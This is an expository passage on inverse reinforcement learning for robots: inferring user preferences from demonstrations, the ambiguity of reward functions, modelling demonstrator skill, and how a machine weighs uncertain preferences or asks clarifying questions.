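The intervention also tests the classifier, not the person. If the classifier mistook all shiny objects for glasses, adding a steel bowl would lower the normal type's validity, and an engineer might conclude that normal users avoid bowls. Angelov (2020) adds in *Composing diverse policies for long-horizon tasks* that the analysis requires a list of known objects and assumes they appear independently of one another.

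A later chapter of the same thesis describes a way to test which parts of a path matter to the demonstrator. While a person guides the arm, the robot pushes it off the expected path. If the person brings the arm back, that part of the path probably matters to them, but if they accept the change, it may not.

### What invalid examples add

Suppose a careful person shows only paths that pass 25 centimetres from the glass. They might also accept a path at 24 centimetres, or even 10. If they also label a path at 12 centimetres as invalid, their limit must lie between 12 and 25 centimetres.

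In *From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications*, Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2020) extended the original study to estimate such limits. Three participants used a two-dimensional simulation to demonstrate how to move a drill across a workbench that held two kinds of object. Their paths no longer had to fit a curve with one control point. A constraint solver then searched for the smallest and largest distances consistent with the labels under a hand-written rule. The rule forbids any point within an inner radius of an object and limits the total penalty for points in a wider zone around it. As printed, the rule penalizes a point at the edge of that zone more than one deeper inside, which is the opposite of what we would expect.

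Valid examples helped to determine the largest possible distance, and invalid examples helped to determine the smallest. The remaining ranges were wide. For the first kind of object, the outer limit of the zone could be from 37 to 135 pixels for one participant, 38 to 145 for another and 49 to 152 for the third, so all three could have had the same limit.

Invalid examples can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *LATMOS* (2025) gives the example of a robot assisting in a hospital, where nobody should demonstrate the task badly on purpose. Labelling a whole path as invalid also doesn't show which part was wrong. Islam therefore penalises a failed run only around the point where it departs from a successful strategy.

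In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) infer unacceptable paths without asking anyone to show them. They assume that the demonstrator is minimising a known cost, such as length, and comes within a fraction *δ* of the best acceptable path. Any path that costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + *δ* must be unacceptable. If someone takes a 114-centimetre path and *δ* is 10%, this rules out every path shorter than 103.6 centimetres, including the 102-centimetre path close to the glass. If *δ* is 15%, the demonstration rules out no paths, because the limit falls to 99.1 centimetres, which is less than the straight-line distance.

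This inference depends on having the right cost function. Someone who merely likes more space would take the same detour as someone who considers the close path unacceptable, but the method would treat both as having a fixed limit.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, provide more recent evidence that successful examples are not enough. They tested three general-purpose reward models, which score videos of robots for how well they carry out an instruction. In one video, a robot hit a bowl while lifting a lid, although it had been told to avoid the bowl, and all three models still gave it high rewards. When the models ranked pairs of attempts, their rankings matched people's 72–77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% for using tools. Guessing would match 50% of the time. Showing one of the models videos of real failures brought its rankings closer to people's.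 The study did not compare users with different preferences, but a model that gives high rewards despite a collision is unlikely to learn how much space a particular user wants.

### Named preferences from one demonstration

A machine can learn from far fewer examples if an engineer specifies the possible preferences in advance. In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm carries tomatoes past an obstacle. The method scores the arm's path on three features: height above the table, distance from the obstacle, and the side on which it passes. It learns preferences about speed separately.

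After each demonstration, the program updates the weights:

new weights = old weights + *α* × (features of the demonstration − features of the robot's own path)

Here *α* is the learning rate, and each feature is a total along the path. If the person passes further to the far side than the robot planned, the weight for that side increases. In a new scene, the program looks for the middle waypoint whose path scores best. A preference such as "pass on the far side of the obstacle" can therefore carry over when the start, goal or obstacle moves.

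Fourteen people first taught the robot preferences of their own choice. Most were satisfied with its paths in new scenes without giving another demonstration. In a second experiment, everyone had to pass on the side nearer the robot, stay far from the obstacle and keep the arm high. Avaei and colleagues trained the method on the mean of four demonstrations from each person. Averaging was reasonable because everyone had been told to pass on the same side. The learned paths differed from the participants' own by an average of 14–20% of the distance from start to goal, compared with 23–39% for paths designed to violate one of the three preferences.

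The approach needs much less data than the 200 labelled paths per type in the pepper shaker study, but it can learn only preferences that the engineer has named. It can also treat an arbitrary choice as a preference, because every demonstration that goes round the obstacle must pass it on one side or the other.

In a simplified case, suppose the side feature is +1 for the far side, 0 for the middle and −1 for the near side. The robot starts with a weight of zero and plans a path over the middle. If an indifferent person goes round the far side, the weight becomes *α* and the robot switches to that side. If the person next goes round the near side, the weight changes by −2*α* to −*α*, and the robot switches to the near side. The weight never settles at zero, the value that would represent indifference.

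A real preference for one side can also depend on something the robot cannot detect, such as the laptop on the right of the table. In another comparison, Avaei and colleagues imagined a user who passed on the near side because of a wall on the far side that the robot did not know about. From one demonstration, their method learned to pass on the near side and did so in all nine new scenes, which would be right only while the wall was still there.

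## How much of what a person wants can demonstrations reveal?

Even if a machine recorded one person moving the shaker past the glass thousands of times, with all the right features and nobody else's demonstrations mixed in, many different reward functions would still explain the recordings. Some of the differences between them are harmless, but others would make the machine act against the person's wishes once something on the table changed.

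### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

If we assume that the person acts optimally, a reward function fits when the action they took in each state leads to at least as much total reward as any alternative:

*Q*(*s*, action taken) ≥ *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every action *a*

A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because both sides are zero. It makes every action optimal, including the ones the person took. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged this ambiguity in the 2000 paper that formally introduced the IRL problem.

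Ruling out the zero reward still leaves many rewards that fit the demonstrations. In the first example, a path's score was *w* times its closest distance to the glass, minus its length. The wide path keeps 17 centimetres further away and is 12 centimetres longer, so someone who always takes it shows only that *w* is above 12/17, or about 0.71. Weights of 0.8, 2 and 200 fit that choice equally well.

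Two changes to a reward function never affect which behaviour is optimal. One is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The other is potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It starts from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*:

new reward = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

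Here *γ* is the discount factor, which says how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. Over a path from *s*₀ to *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the additions sum to

[*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + …

Every potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If Φ is zero at the goal, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. All paths from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

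For example, let Φ be 10 within 10 centimetres of the glass and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The new reward adds a bonus of 10 points when the shaker enters this zone and subtracts 10 when it leaves. The two cancel out on every complete path, so an engineer who looked only at the bonus would wrongly think the person enjoyed being near the glass.

### What mistakes reveal

Someone who sometimes chooses the worse path reveals more about their preferences than someone who never does, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how strongly they prefer the better path, provided that *β* is already known. Under the Boltzmann model with *β* = 0.1, a person who takes the wide path 90% of the time must prefer it by 22 points, which gives *w* = 2.

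Even with *β* known, two ambiguities remain, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove. One is shaping. The other arises when an action can have several outcomes, because behaviour then depends only on the average reward over those outcomes. Suppose a quick movement past the glass knocks it over 10% of the time. Three people could value the outcomes like this:

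| Attitude | Glass stands | Glass falls | Average at 10% risk | Average at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes a fall | +1 | −9 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes a fall | −1 | +9 | 0 | −0.9 |

While the risk is 10%, all three people behave the same way, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. If a rubber mat under the glass lowers the risk to 1%, the first person favors the quick movement more strongly and the third begins to avoid it. Skalse and colleagues note that this ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the situation and the action, but a person who cares about a glass presumably cares about the outcome.

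### When the ambiguity matters

These ambiguities are harmless if the machine only ever does the task under the same conditions, because every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same best behaviour. They become a problem when the machine uses the reward in a different environment. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that two rewards that explain the same demonstrations perfectly can be at distance 1 in a new environment, even if it differs from the old one in only one state.

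The same holds for a change of discount factor, and the shaping formula shows why a tiny change is enough. Take a person who wants nothing, so that the true reward is zero, and shape it with the person's discount factor *γ*₁. If the machine then plans with *γ*₂, the additions no longer cancel. Apart from the fixed term −Φ(*s*₀), the total for a path is

(*γ*₁ − *γ*₂) × [Φ(*s*₁) + *γ*₂Φ(*s*₂) + *γ*₂²Φ(*s*₃) + …]

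With *γ*₁ = 0.99 and *γ*₂ = 0.98, a potential of 1,000 near the glass makes each step there worth 10 points before discounting. We can make the potential, and therefore the mistaken preference, as large as we like without changing the demonstrations.

These worst-case results concern what a learner can guarantee when it considers every possible reward function. Restricting the learner to a short list of features excludes most of the strange ones. For example, no weights on length and closest distance can produce a bonus for entering a zone and an equal penalty for leaving it. But the engineer then depends on having listed the right features.

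Demonstrations in several environments also narrow the possibilities. If the person accepts a detour of 30 centimetres to gain 17 centimetres of space, but refuses a detour of 40 for the same gain, then *w* lies between about 1.8 (30/17) and 2.4 (40/17). Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each source settles something the other leaves open. They add that most sources leave similar things open when the environment stays the same, which is a reason to move the glass rather than record the same scene again.

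### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the learner has an exact model of how the person's behaviour depends on what they want. Real people don't follow the Boltzmann model or any other simple formula, so it matters how much error in the model a learner can tolerate. For each of the standard models, Skalse and Abate work out which kinds of real behaviour still lead the learner to an acceptable reward.

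A learner that uses the Boltzmann model can still rank all policies correctly if its value of *β* is wrong, but any other error in the model can make the ranking wrong. For example, assuming *β* = 0.2 when the truth is 0.1 halves every weight in the learned reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If the learner only has to identify the best policies, the person doesn't have to follow the Boltzmann model, as long as they take every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the learner instead assumes that people act optimally, any error in that assumption can make it fail at either task.

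The condition that the best action is the most frequent one can easily fail. Suppose the careful person, whose true *w* is 2, uses a controller that pulls the arm inwards, so that 60% of their paths end up close to the glass. With *β* = 0.1, fitting the Boltzmann model to these choices gives *w* = 0.47, slightly below the hurried person's 0.5.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. This is worrying because most IRL algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate per step, while much behavioural research finds that they give extra weight to the immediate future. Experimental results are less bleak than the theorems. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues ran experiments in 2021 with many models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred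 reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

### What people want and how well they pursue it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a better model of people cannot be learned from the same demonstrations used to infer what they want without further assumptions.

A person can be modelled as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A machine observes only the policy *p*(*R*) and must infer both *R* and *p* from it. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

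Here are four explanations of a person who carries the shaker past the glass at 8 centimetres:

| What the person wants | How the person pursues it |
|---|---|
| A short path, whatever the risk to the glass | Steers accurately |
| Plenty of space around the glass | Has an unsteady hand and drifts inwards |
| Nothing in particular | Makes these movements regardless |
| The longest path possible | Reliably picks the worst option |

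All four predict the same path. Recording the person in more scenes can resolve the ambiguities above, but not this one, because the planner may describe a different mistake in each scene. If a machine has no information about the planner, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

#### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

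The last two explanations in the table are absurd, and scientists usually dismiss absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can obtain the behaviour by running one on the other, which takes hardly any extra code. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
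2. The absurd explanations take hardly any extra code either. One consists of the behaviour, an instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Both are close to the shortest possible.
3. A reasonable explanation has to say which actions are mistakes and how large they are. That takes information beyond the behaviour, which makes the explanation longer.

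A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations over the reasonable one. It also fails to distinguish a reasonable explanation from its opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and always acts against their own wishes, because the two programs differ by only a couple of minus signs.

The first two steps are close to a proof if the programming language can express these basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

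They also give an example in which two sensible explanations are exact opposites. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has an almost unbeatable hand, but Bob is betting very confidently. She stays in the game. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his manner that he has the better cards. Her decision alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but knowing how she reached it would.

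### Assumptions that may be enough

People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They say their result is no reason for despair, and hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will let a machine work out what people want too.

In the table example, we can discard the last two rows if we make the modest assumptions that people generally try to get what they want and tend to succeed more often with practice. We still don't know whether the person prefers short paths or has an unsteady hand, but evidence can settle that, because someone with an unsteady hand should also wobble where the table is empty.

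Speech can help too. If a person says "I meant to leave more room", that nearly settles which row is right. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speech is another kind of behaviour, so the sentence is informative only if we assume that people usually mean what they say, which few would dispute.

The theorem therefore rules out learning values from behaviour without assumptions, but it shows little about how strong those assumptions must be. The results on wrong models matter here because even a modest assumption that is slightly false can lead to a badly wrong reward. Shah and colleagues tried an intermediate approach in 2019, starting from a planner that is nearly Boltzmann-rational and adjusting it to fit people's systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a promising first try, while Skalse and Abate report that it ran into significant practical difficulties.

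### Estimating skill and preference together

A simple version of this idea keeps the Boltzmann form but treats the amount of randomness as unknown. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, define expertise as the ability to choose the actions that best serve one's own aims. Their program starts with a list of possible preferences *θ* and skill levels *k*, and updates the probability of each combination after a demonstration *x*:

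*P*(*θ*, *k* | *x*) ∝ *P*(*x* | *θ*, *k*) *P*(*θ*, *k*)

In the glass example, suppose *β* is known to be 0.1 and a hurried person and a careful one are equally likely at first. After five close paths in a row, the hurried person is about 7,000 times as likely as the careful one. But a careful person might be so unskilled as to pass close half the time. The hurried person is only 2.2 times as likely as that one, so if people may be clumsy, the five paths are only weak evidence of hurry.

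Carreno-Medrano and colleagues first tested the method on simulated drivers who steered a robot through grids with roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. When the program assumed the wrong skill level, the preferences it inferred led to losses about 100 times as large as when it estimated skill and preferences together. It could roughly estimate a driver's skill after 5 runs, but needed about 15 to estimate the preferences well. These figures depend on the driver's true combination of skill and preferences being on the program's list of candidates. When it wasn't, the losses were about six times as large.

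#### Six people driving a warehouse robot

They then used recordings from an earlier study in which people drew up rules for a robot in a simulated warehouse, marking preferred roads and restricted areas, and afterwards steered the robot to a destination themselves. Six people had usable recordings, with one run each. The program considered 95 combinations of preference and skill, and produced these estimates:

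| Person | Randomness (low = skilled) | Weight on short path / avoiding restricted areas / using roads | Own run on roads | Ideal run on roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.28 | 0.64 / 0.36 / 0 | 58% | 0% |
| 02 | 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 85% | 93% |
| 05 | 0.99 | 0.66 / 0 / 0.34 | 76% | 97% |
| 06 | 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0 | 43% | 29% |
| 07 | 0.87 | 0.67 / 0.06 / 0.27 | 74% | 97% |
| 08 | 1.00 | 0.67 / 0 / 0.33 | 74% | 100% |

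The last column describes the run that a highly skilled driver with the inferred preferences would make. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues conclude that the method can recover what people wanted even when they failed to show it. The ideal runs are indeed shorter and usually break fewer rules. But the drivers' true preferences are unknown, and some of the estimates fit poorly with the best available evidence, the rules the drivers had drawn up themselves. Person 01 marked preferred roads and spent more than half the run on them, yet according to the estimate, roads didn't matter to this person. Person 08 marked restricted areas and never entered one, but received a weight of zero for avoiding them.

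Person 07's run was among the shortest and never entered a restricted area, but the program rated the driver as unskilled. It had found two good explanations: a skilled driver who doesn't care about roads, and an unskilled one who doesn't care about restricted areas. The estimates in the table are averages over all the combinations, so they fall between the two explanations and match neither. This is mode averaging again, applied to beliefs about a person instead of paths past a glass. Reporting both explanations with their probabilities would have been more useful.

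### People who do not demonstrate what they prefer

A method that estimates skill still assumes that people are trying to show the behaviour they want from the robot. Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera tested this assumption in 2026. In a first study, ten people chose from a limited set of robot movements. The options lay on a Pareto front, so none could be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. In the main study, 20 people used a graphical interface to explore such trade-offs for several household tasks.

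ELSP, which published the work, describes how a session went in its press release, *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*. A participant demonstrated a task, such as putting a dish into a dishwasher, and the robot repeated it while adjusting its movement to the participant's feedback. The participant then demonstrated another task, such as closing the dishwasher, and the robot tried to reuse what it had learned.

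The preferences differed between people and between tasks, especially in how smooth the movement should be, which limits how much a robot can carry over from one task to the next. Participants also wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved it, and the researchers concluded that "users do not perform demonstrations according to their preferences". The tasks were short and involved a single robot arm, so the finding may not extend to other features, such as how much space people want around a glass.

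The gap could have two causes. People may be unable to guide a robot arm as smoothly as they would like, in which case a good model of their skill could correct for it. Or they may be content with how they move but want a machine to move differently. Modeling their skill would not help then, because the demonstrations would accurately show how they like to move but not how they want the machine to move.

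The controls can also hide a preference, even when the demonstrator is skilled. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a joystick that moves an arm only within a horizontal plane. Someone who would like to lift the shaker over the glass can't show this, and has to go round it on one side. The recording then contains a choice between two routes, both of which the person likes less than going over the glass. Asking the person to compare movements can help. In an experiment by Bıyık, participants rated a robot that had learned from demonstrations and 15 such comparisons as better at the task than one that had learned from demonstrations alone.

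### Demonstrations as a way to learn values

Whether this counts against IRL depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that an engineer who uses IRL to imitate a skill doesn't need the demonstrator's true preferences, as long as the learned reward produces good imitation. Those preferences are necessary when a machine is meant to learn human values, because it will act in situations that nobody demonstrated and may have abilities that no demonstrator had.

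Armstrong and Mindermann are the most pessimistic, arguing that current IRL methods alone can never identify a reasonable reward function for a person, however powerful the methods become. They also warn that if a machine correctly infers what a person wants and how badly they pursue it, it can often achieve more by taking the decision away from them. If it misclassifies a preference as an error, it will override a choice the person meant to make. In the glass example, a machine that attributes every close path to an unsteady hand would keep pushing the hurried person's arm outwards.

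The case for IRL depends on what engineers add to it. The theorems apply when nothing is assumed about how behaviour relates to wants, or when the reward can take any form. An engineer can specify features, model human error, vary the scenes, and collect other kinds of evidence. This seems realistic for a task with a shaker and a glass, where people can list most of what matters and easily see mistakes. It is much less certain for human values, because nobody has a complete list of features or an agreed account of which human choices are mistakes.

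Sorting demonstrations into behaviour types removes the false assumption that everybody has the same reward function. Within each type, the learner still has to choose among the rewards that fit, rely on a model of how people act, and assume that people showed what they wanted. Errors in these steps can create false types. Suppose two people both have a *w* of 2, but one uses the controller that pulls inwards. IRL gives that person a weight of 0.47 and the other a weight of 2, so a program that sorts by reward would label one hurried and the other careful.

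## How should a machine act when it is unsure which preferences a user has?

An engineer who has sorted old demonstrations into behaviour types and learned a reward function for each still doesn't know which type a new user belongs to. The way the user first guides the arm gives some evidence, but the machine will usually have to choose a route or ask a question before the user's type is clear.

### Updating the belief

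Suppose there are two types of user. Type A scores a path to the left of the glass at 1 and a path to the right at 0.4. Type B reverses these scores. Both score a collision at −10.

The machine's belief is the probability it assigns to each type. Initially, this is the type's share of the earlier demonstrations. After the new user demonstrates a path *x*, the machine uses Bayes' rule to compute the updated belief, *P*(type *i* | *x*). It multiplies each type's share by the probability that this type would choose *x*, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The expectation step of multi-intention IRL uses the same calculation.

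Under the Boltzmann model with *β* = 0.68, a type A user goes left 60% of the time and a type B user 40%. If the types are equally common, one run to the left raises the probability that the user is type A from 0.5 to 0.6. A second raises it to 0.69 and a third to 0.77. Each run to the right cancels one to the left.

With evidence this weak, the belief depends heavily on the starting shares. If 30% of the earlier demonstrations came from type A, the belief in A after one left-hand run is only 0.39. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues therefore have to assume that the new user comes from the same population as the earlier demonstrators.

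Bayes' rule also assumes that one of the listed types is right. Suppose the user doesn't care about the side and picks one at random each time. The probabilities of A and B must still add up to 1, so the belief drifts between them. After 100 runs, the machine has an almost even chance of being more than 95% sure of one type. An engineer can guard against this by adding an indifferent type to the list.

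### Averaging the rewards instead of the actions

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues derive what the machine should do with its belief if it wants the highest expected reward. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the share of time, suitably discounted, that a policy spends taking action *a* in state *s*. The policy's value under a reward function *r* is then Σ *f*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*). Averaging this value over the types gives

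Σᵢ *P*(type *i* | *x*) Σ *f*(*s*, *a*) *rᵢ*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *f*(*s*, *a*) [Σᵢ *P*(type *i* | *x*) *rᵢ*(*s*, *a*)]

The two sides differ only in the order of the sums. We can swap the sums because the policy does the same thing for every type of user, so *f* doesn't depend on the type. The expression in square brackets is a single reward function, the belief-weighted average of the types' rewards. An ordinary planner can find the best policy for this reward function, and that policy has the highest expected reward.

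With a belief of 0.6 in type A, the average works out like this:

| Path | Type A | Type B | Belief-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 |
| Right | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64 |
| Through the middle | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The machine goes left. If it averaged the types' favourite actions instead, with the bulky gripper and crossing points at +0.30 and −0.30 metres, it would aim for 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.06 metres and hit the glass. Averaging actions creates a new path without checking how any type would score it. When the machine averages rewards, it scores each path as each type would and then combines the scores, so a path that every type scores at −10 averages −10, whatever probabilities the machine assigns to the types.

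A compromise can still have the highest averaged reward. If the arm can lift the shaker over the glass and both types score that at 0.8, that option beats the 0.76 average for going left, even though neither type likes it best. A machine that acted only for the most probable type would not choose it.

The rule also accounts for how much each type of user could lose. The careful person from the first example loses 22 points on a close path, while the hurried person loses only 3.5 on a wide one, so the wide path has the higher expected score whenever the chance that the user is careful is more than about 14% (3.5 / (22 + 3.5)).

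### When one type's scores are ten times larger

Now multiply all of type B's scores by 10. Type B's optimal behaviour stays exactly the same, since right is still better than left and a collision is still worst. But the averages change:

- left: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2
- right: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.24

The machine now goes right, even though its evidence about the user is the same. It would go left again only if the odds that the user is type A exceeded 10 to 1, which takes six left-hand runs in a row instead of one.

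Adding a constant to all of type B's scores would not change which path has the best average, because it raises every path's average equally. Changing the scale of the scores can. Optimal behaviour doesn't reveal that scale, and noisy behaviour reveals only the product of *β* and the reward. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set *β* to 0.5 for everyone, so a type that chooses more consistently gets larger learned rewards. In the average, a user who chooses consistently could then outweigh one who cares just as much but chooses less consistently.

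The 14% threshold for the careful person also depends on the scale. Both people's scores drop by one point per centimetre of path, so an extra centimetre counts equally for both. If the hurried person minds it five times as much, the wide path lowers that person's score by 17.5 points and the threshold rises to about 44%.

#### Putting the scores on a common scale

An engineer can rescale the scores so that each type's best path scores 1 and its worst scores 0. This undoes the tenfold change, and the machine goes left again. However, the result depends on which paths are compared. Suppose type B keeps its original scores for left and right but scores a collision at −100. Its scores now span 101 points and type A's span 11, so rescaling shrinks type B's preference for the right to about a ninth of type A's preference for the left. Type B then has less influence on which side the machine chooses,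 only because it minds collisions more.

Another option is to limit the overall size of the weights. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, require the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. The effect of this limit depends on the units of the features, because the same preference has a weight 100 times as large when distance is measured in metres instead of centimetres. No rescaling can recover how strongly people feel from behaviour that doesn't show it, so each way of rescaling is a decision about how to compare people.

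### Protecting the worst-off type

A more cautious machine could use the maximin rule, which chooses the policy under which the worst-off type does best. In the original example, always going left or always going right leaves one type with 0.4. Tossing a coin gives both types 0.7 on average, so a machine following this rule would toss the coin. MaxMin-RLHF applies this kind of rule to training language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among the alternatives to a single pooled reward.

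Maximin doesn't account for how likely each type is, so it protects a type with a 1% probability as much as one with 99%. It also depends on the scale of the scores. If type B's scores are multiplied by 10, type A has the lower score on either side, so a machine using maximin always goes left, as type A prefers. The same change pushes the averaged-reward rule towards type B's preference.

A third possibility is to maximise the product of the types' scores, known as Nash welfare. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* compares an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first option has the higher product, 4 against 3. Multiplying one type's scores by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the choice stays the same. But the product depends on where each type's zero lies, which behaviour doesn't reveal either.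 In the original example, left and right tie with products of 0.4, but adding 1 to all of type B's scores makes left win by 1.4 to 0.8.

### What a question is worth

With the original scores and a belief of 0.6, going left has an expected score of 0.76. If the machine knew the user's type, it could always choose the side that scores 1, so a question that reveals the type is worth up to 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.

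*MIGU* (2026), a planning method for robots that receive ambiguous instructions, turns this comparison into a rule:

value of asking = −cost of the question + Σ *P*(answer) × (expected score of acting after that answer)

The machine should ask the user only if the expected score from asking is higher than the expected score from acting now. If a question lowers the score by 0.1, asking is worth 0.9. When the machine is 90% sure that the user prefers left, acting now is worth 0.94, so it should go left without asking. Asking and acting now are worth the same when it is about 83% sure.

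A question is worth less when the user's answer is less reliable. If the answer is correct 90% of the time, the expected score after asking is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94, and the question is worth 0.18. If it is correct only 60% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because even an answer of "right" would only bring the belief back to 0.5, where left is as good as right and the machine has no reason to change its route.

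*MIGU* allows one question and considers only the task at hand. If someone will use the arm a hundred times, the answer helps in every later run, so asking can be worthwhile even when the penalty for asking outweighs the benefit in a single run. The penalty must also be in the same units as the rewards, so the decision to ask again depends on how each type's rewards are scaled. If type B's scores are multiplied by 10, the average reward is 4.6 when the type is known and 4.24 when the machine acts without asking, so the value of the question rises from 0.24 to 0.36.

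Many current systems don't ask the user for clarification when they should. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for robotic agents, counts 964 failures in which a model received an ambiguous request, picked one plausible target, and proceeded as if the request were clear.

### Asking "left or right?"

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that decides, without using rewards, whether to ask the user a question. In one task, a robot arm has to insert a block into a hole on the left or the right, and its diffusion policy learned from demonstrations of both. A user might say "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" without telling the robot which hand is dominant.

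The robot first samples ten action sequences from its policy. A learned model predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model (a model that handles both images and text) describes the outcomes in words. The same kind of model then lists what the user might mean, estimates a probability for each intent *θ*, and judges which outcomes would suit it:

*P*(option) = Σ *P*(option | *θ*) *P*(*θ* | instruction)

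Including "none of the above" among the options helps with mode collapse. If all ten samples go to the right-hand hole, a model that compares only those samples will confidently choose that hole. If the model also allows for the user being left-handed, some of the probability moves to "none of the above".

Language models are often overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues calibrate the probabilities with conformal prediction. They collected 80 test situations, labelled every correct option, and set a probability cut-off intended to keep all the correct options at least 85% of the time. The robot keeps every option above the cut-off. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several options remain, it asks. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movement and learns from the correction.

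In a task with a cup and two bins, choosing among the samples without calibration raised success by 45% for clear instructions but only 15% for ambiguous ones. Asking questions added another 15% for the ambiguous instructions. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. People intervened in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. The intervention rates count a question as a single step, which favours a system that asks.

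The method avoids the scale problem because it compares probabilities instead of scores. But this also means the robot can't tell how much an answer matters, so it will ask a user who barely cares about the side as readily as one who cares a lot.

A user can also resolve some of the ambiguity by rejecting bad attempts. *Addressing Ambiguity in Imitation Learning through Product of Experts based Negative Feedback* (Bateman, Tyrrell and Zhu, 2026) starts from a policy that averages different routes around an obstacle and often hits it. When a person marks a failed path, the program multiplies the policy's probabilities by a factor that is low along that path. The program makes no change in regions that at least half the demonstrations pass through, such as the start and the goal.

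According to the paper's discussion, success on a real robot rose from 10% to 100% after five rounds of this, but the results section gives 30% to 80% for three demonstrations. The marks show which paths fail but don't show which successful path the user prefers. A user could presumably also reject a safe path on the wrong side, but Bateman and colleagues did not test this.

### Choosing what to ask

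When the preferences are a continuous range of weights instead of two types, the program has many questions to choose from. A common approach is to show the user two paths and ask which is better. The program picks the pair with the highest information gain, meaning the pair whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights.

Merker and colleagues add a way to aim the questions at what the demonstrations left unclear. Someone might guide a robot arm holding a mug of coffee carefully past a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. A robot using ordinary IRL may infer that the distance to the person hardly matters. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the same researchers had pointed out that demonstrations alone can't show whether such indifference is real. They had proposed that the robot name the feature and ask for more demonstrations.

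The new method asks for comparisons instead. It divides the features into three groups and adjusts the belief for each:

- For features the person demonstrated well, such as distance from the laptop, it keeps what the robot has learned.
- For relevant features the person neglected, it discards the estimate and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For features that probably don't matter to the task, such as distance from an apple, it pulls the weight towards zero.

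Most of the uncertainty then lies in the neglected features, so pairs that differ in those features have the highest information gain. In simulations, the robot's choices after five questions scored 13.0% higher than with the standard method, and the largest advantage was 30.8%.

Twelve people then answered ten questions per task. Adjusting the belief improved the learned reward, as did telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about, and doing both worked best. But the researchers told participants which goals to pursue and gave the program the correct grouping of features, so the study doesn't show how well the method finds people's own preferences.

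When an explanation tells people to focus on one feature, their answers provide little information about how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with these explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature.

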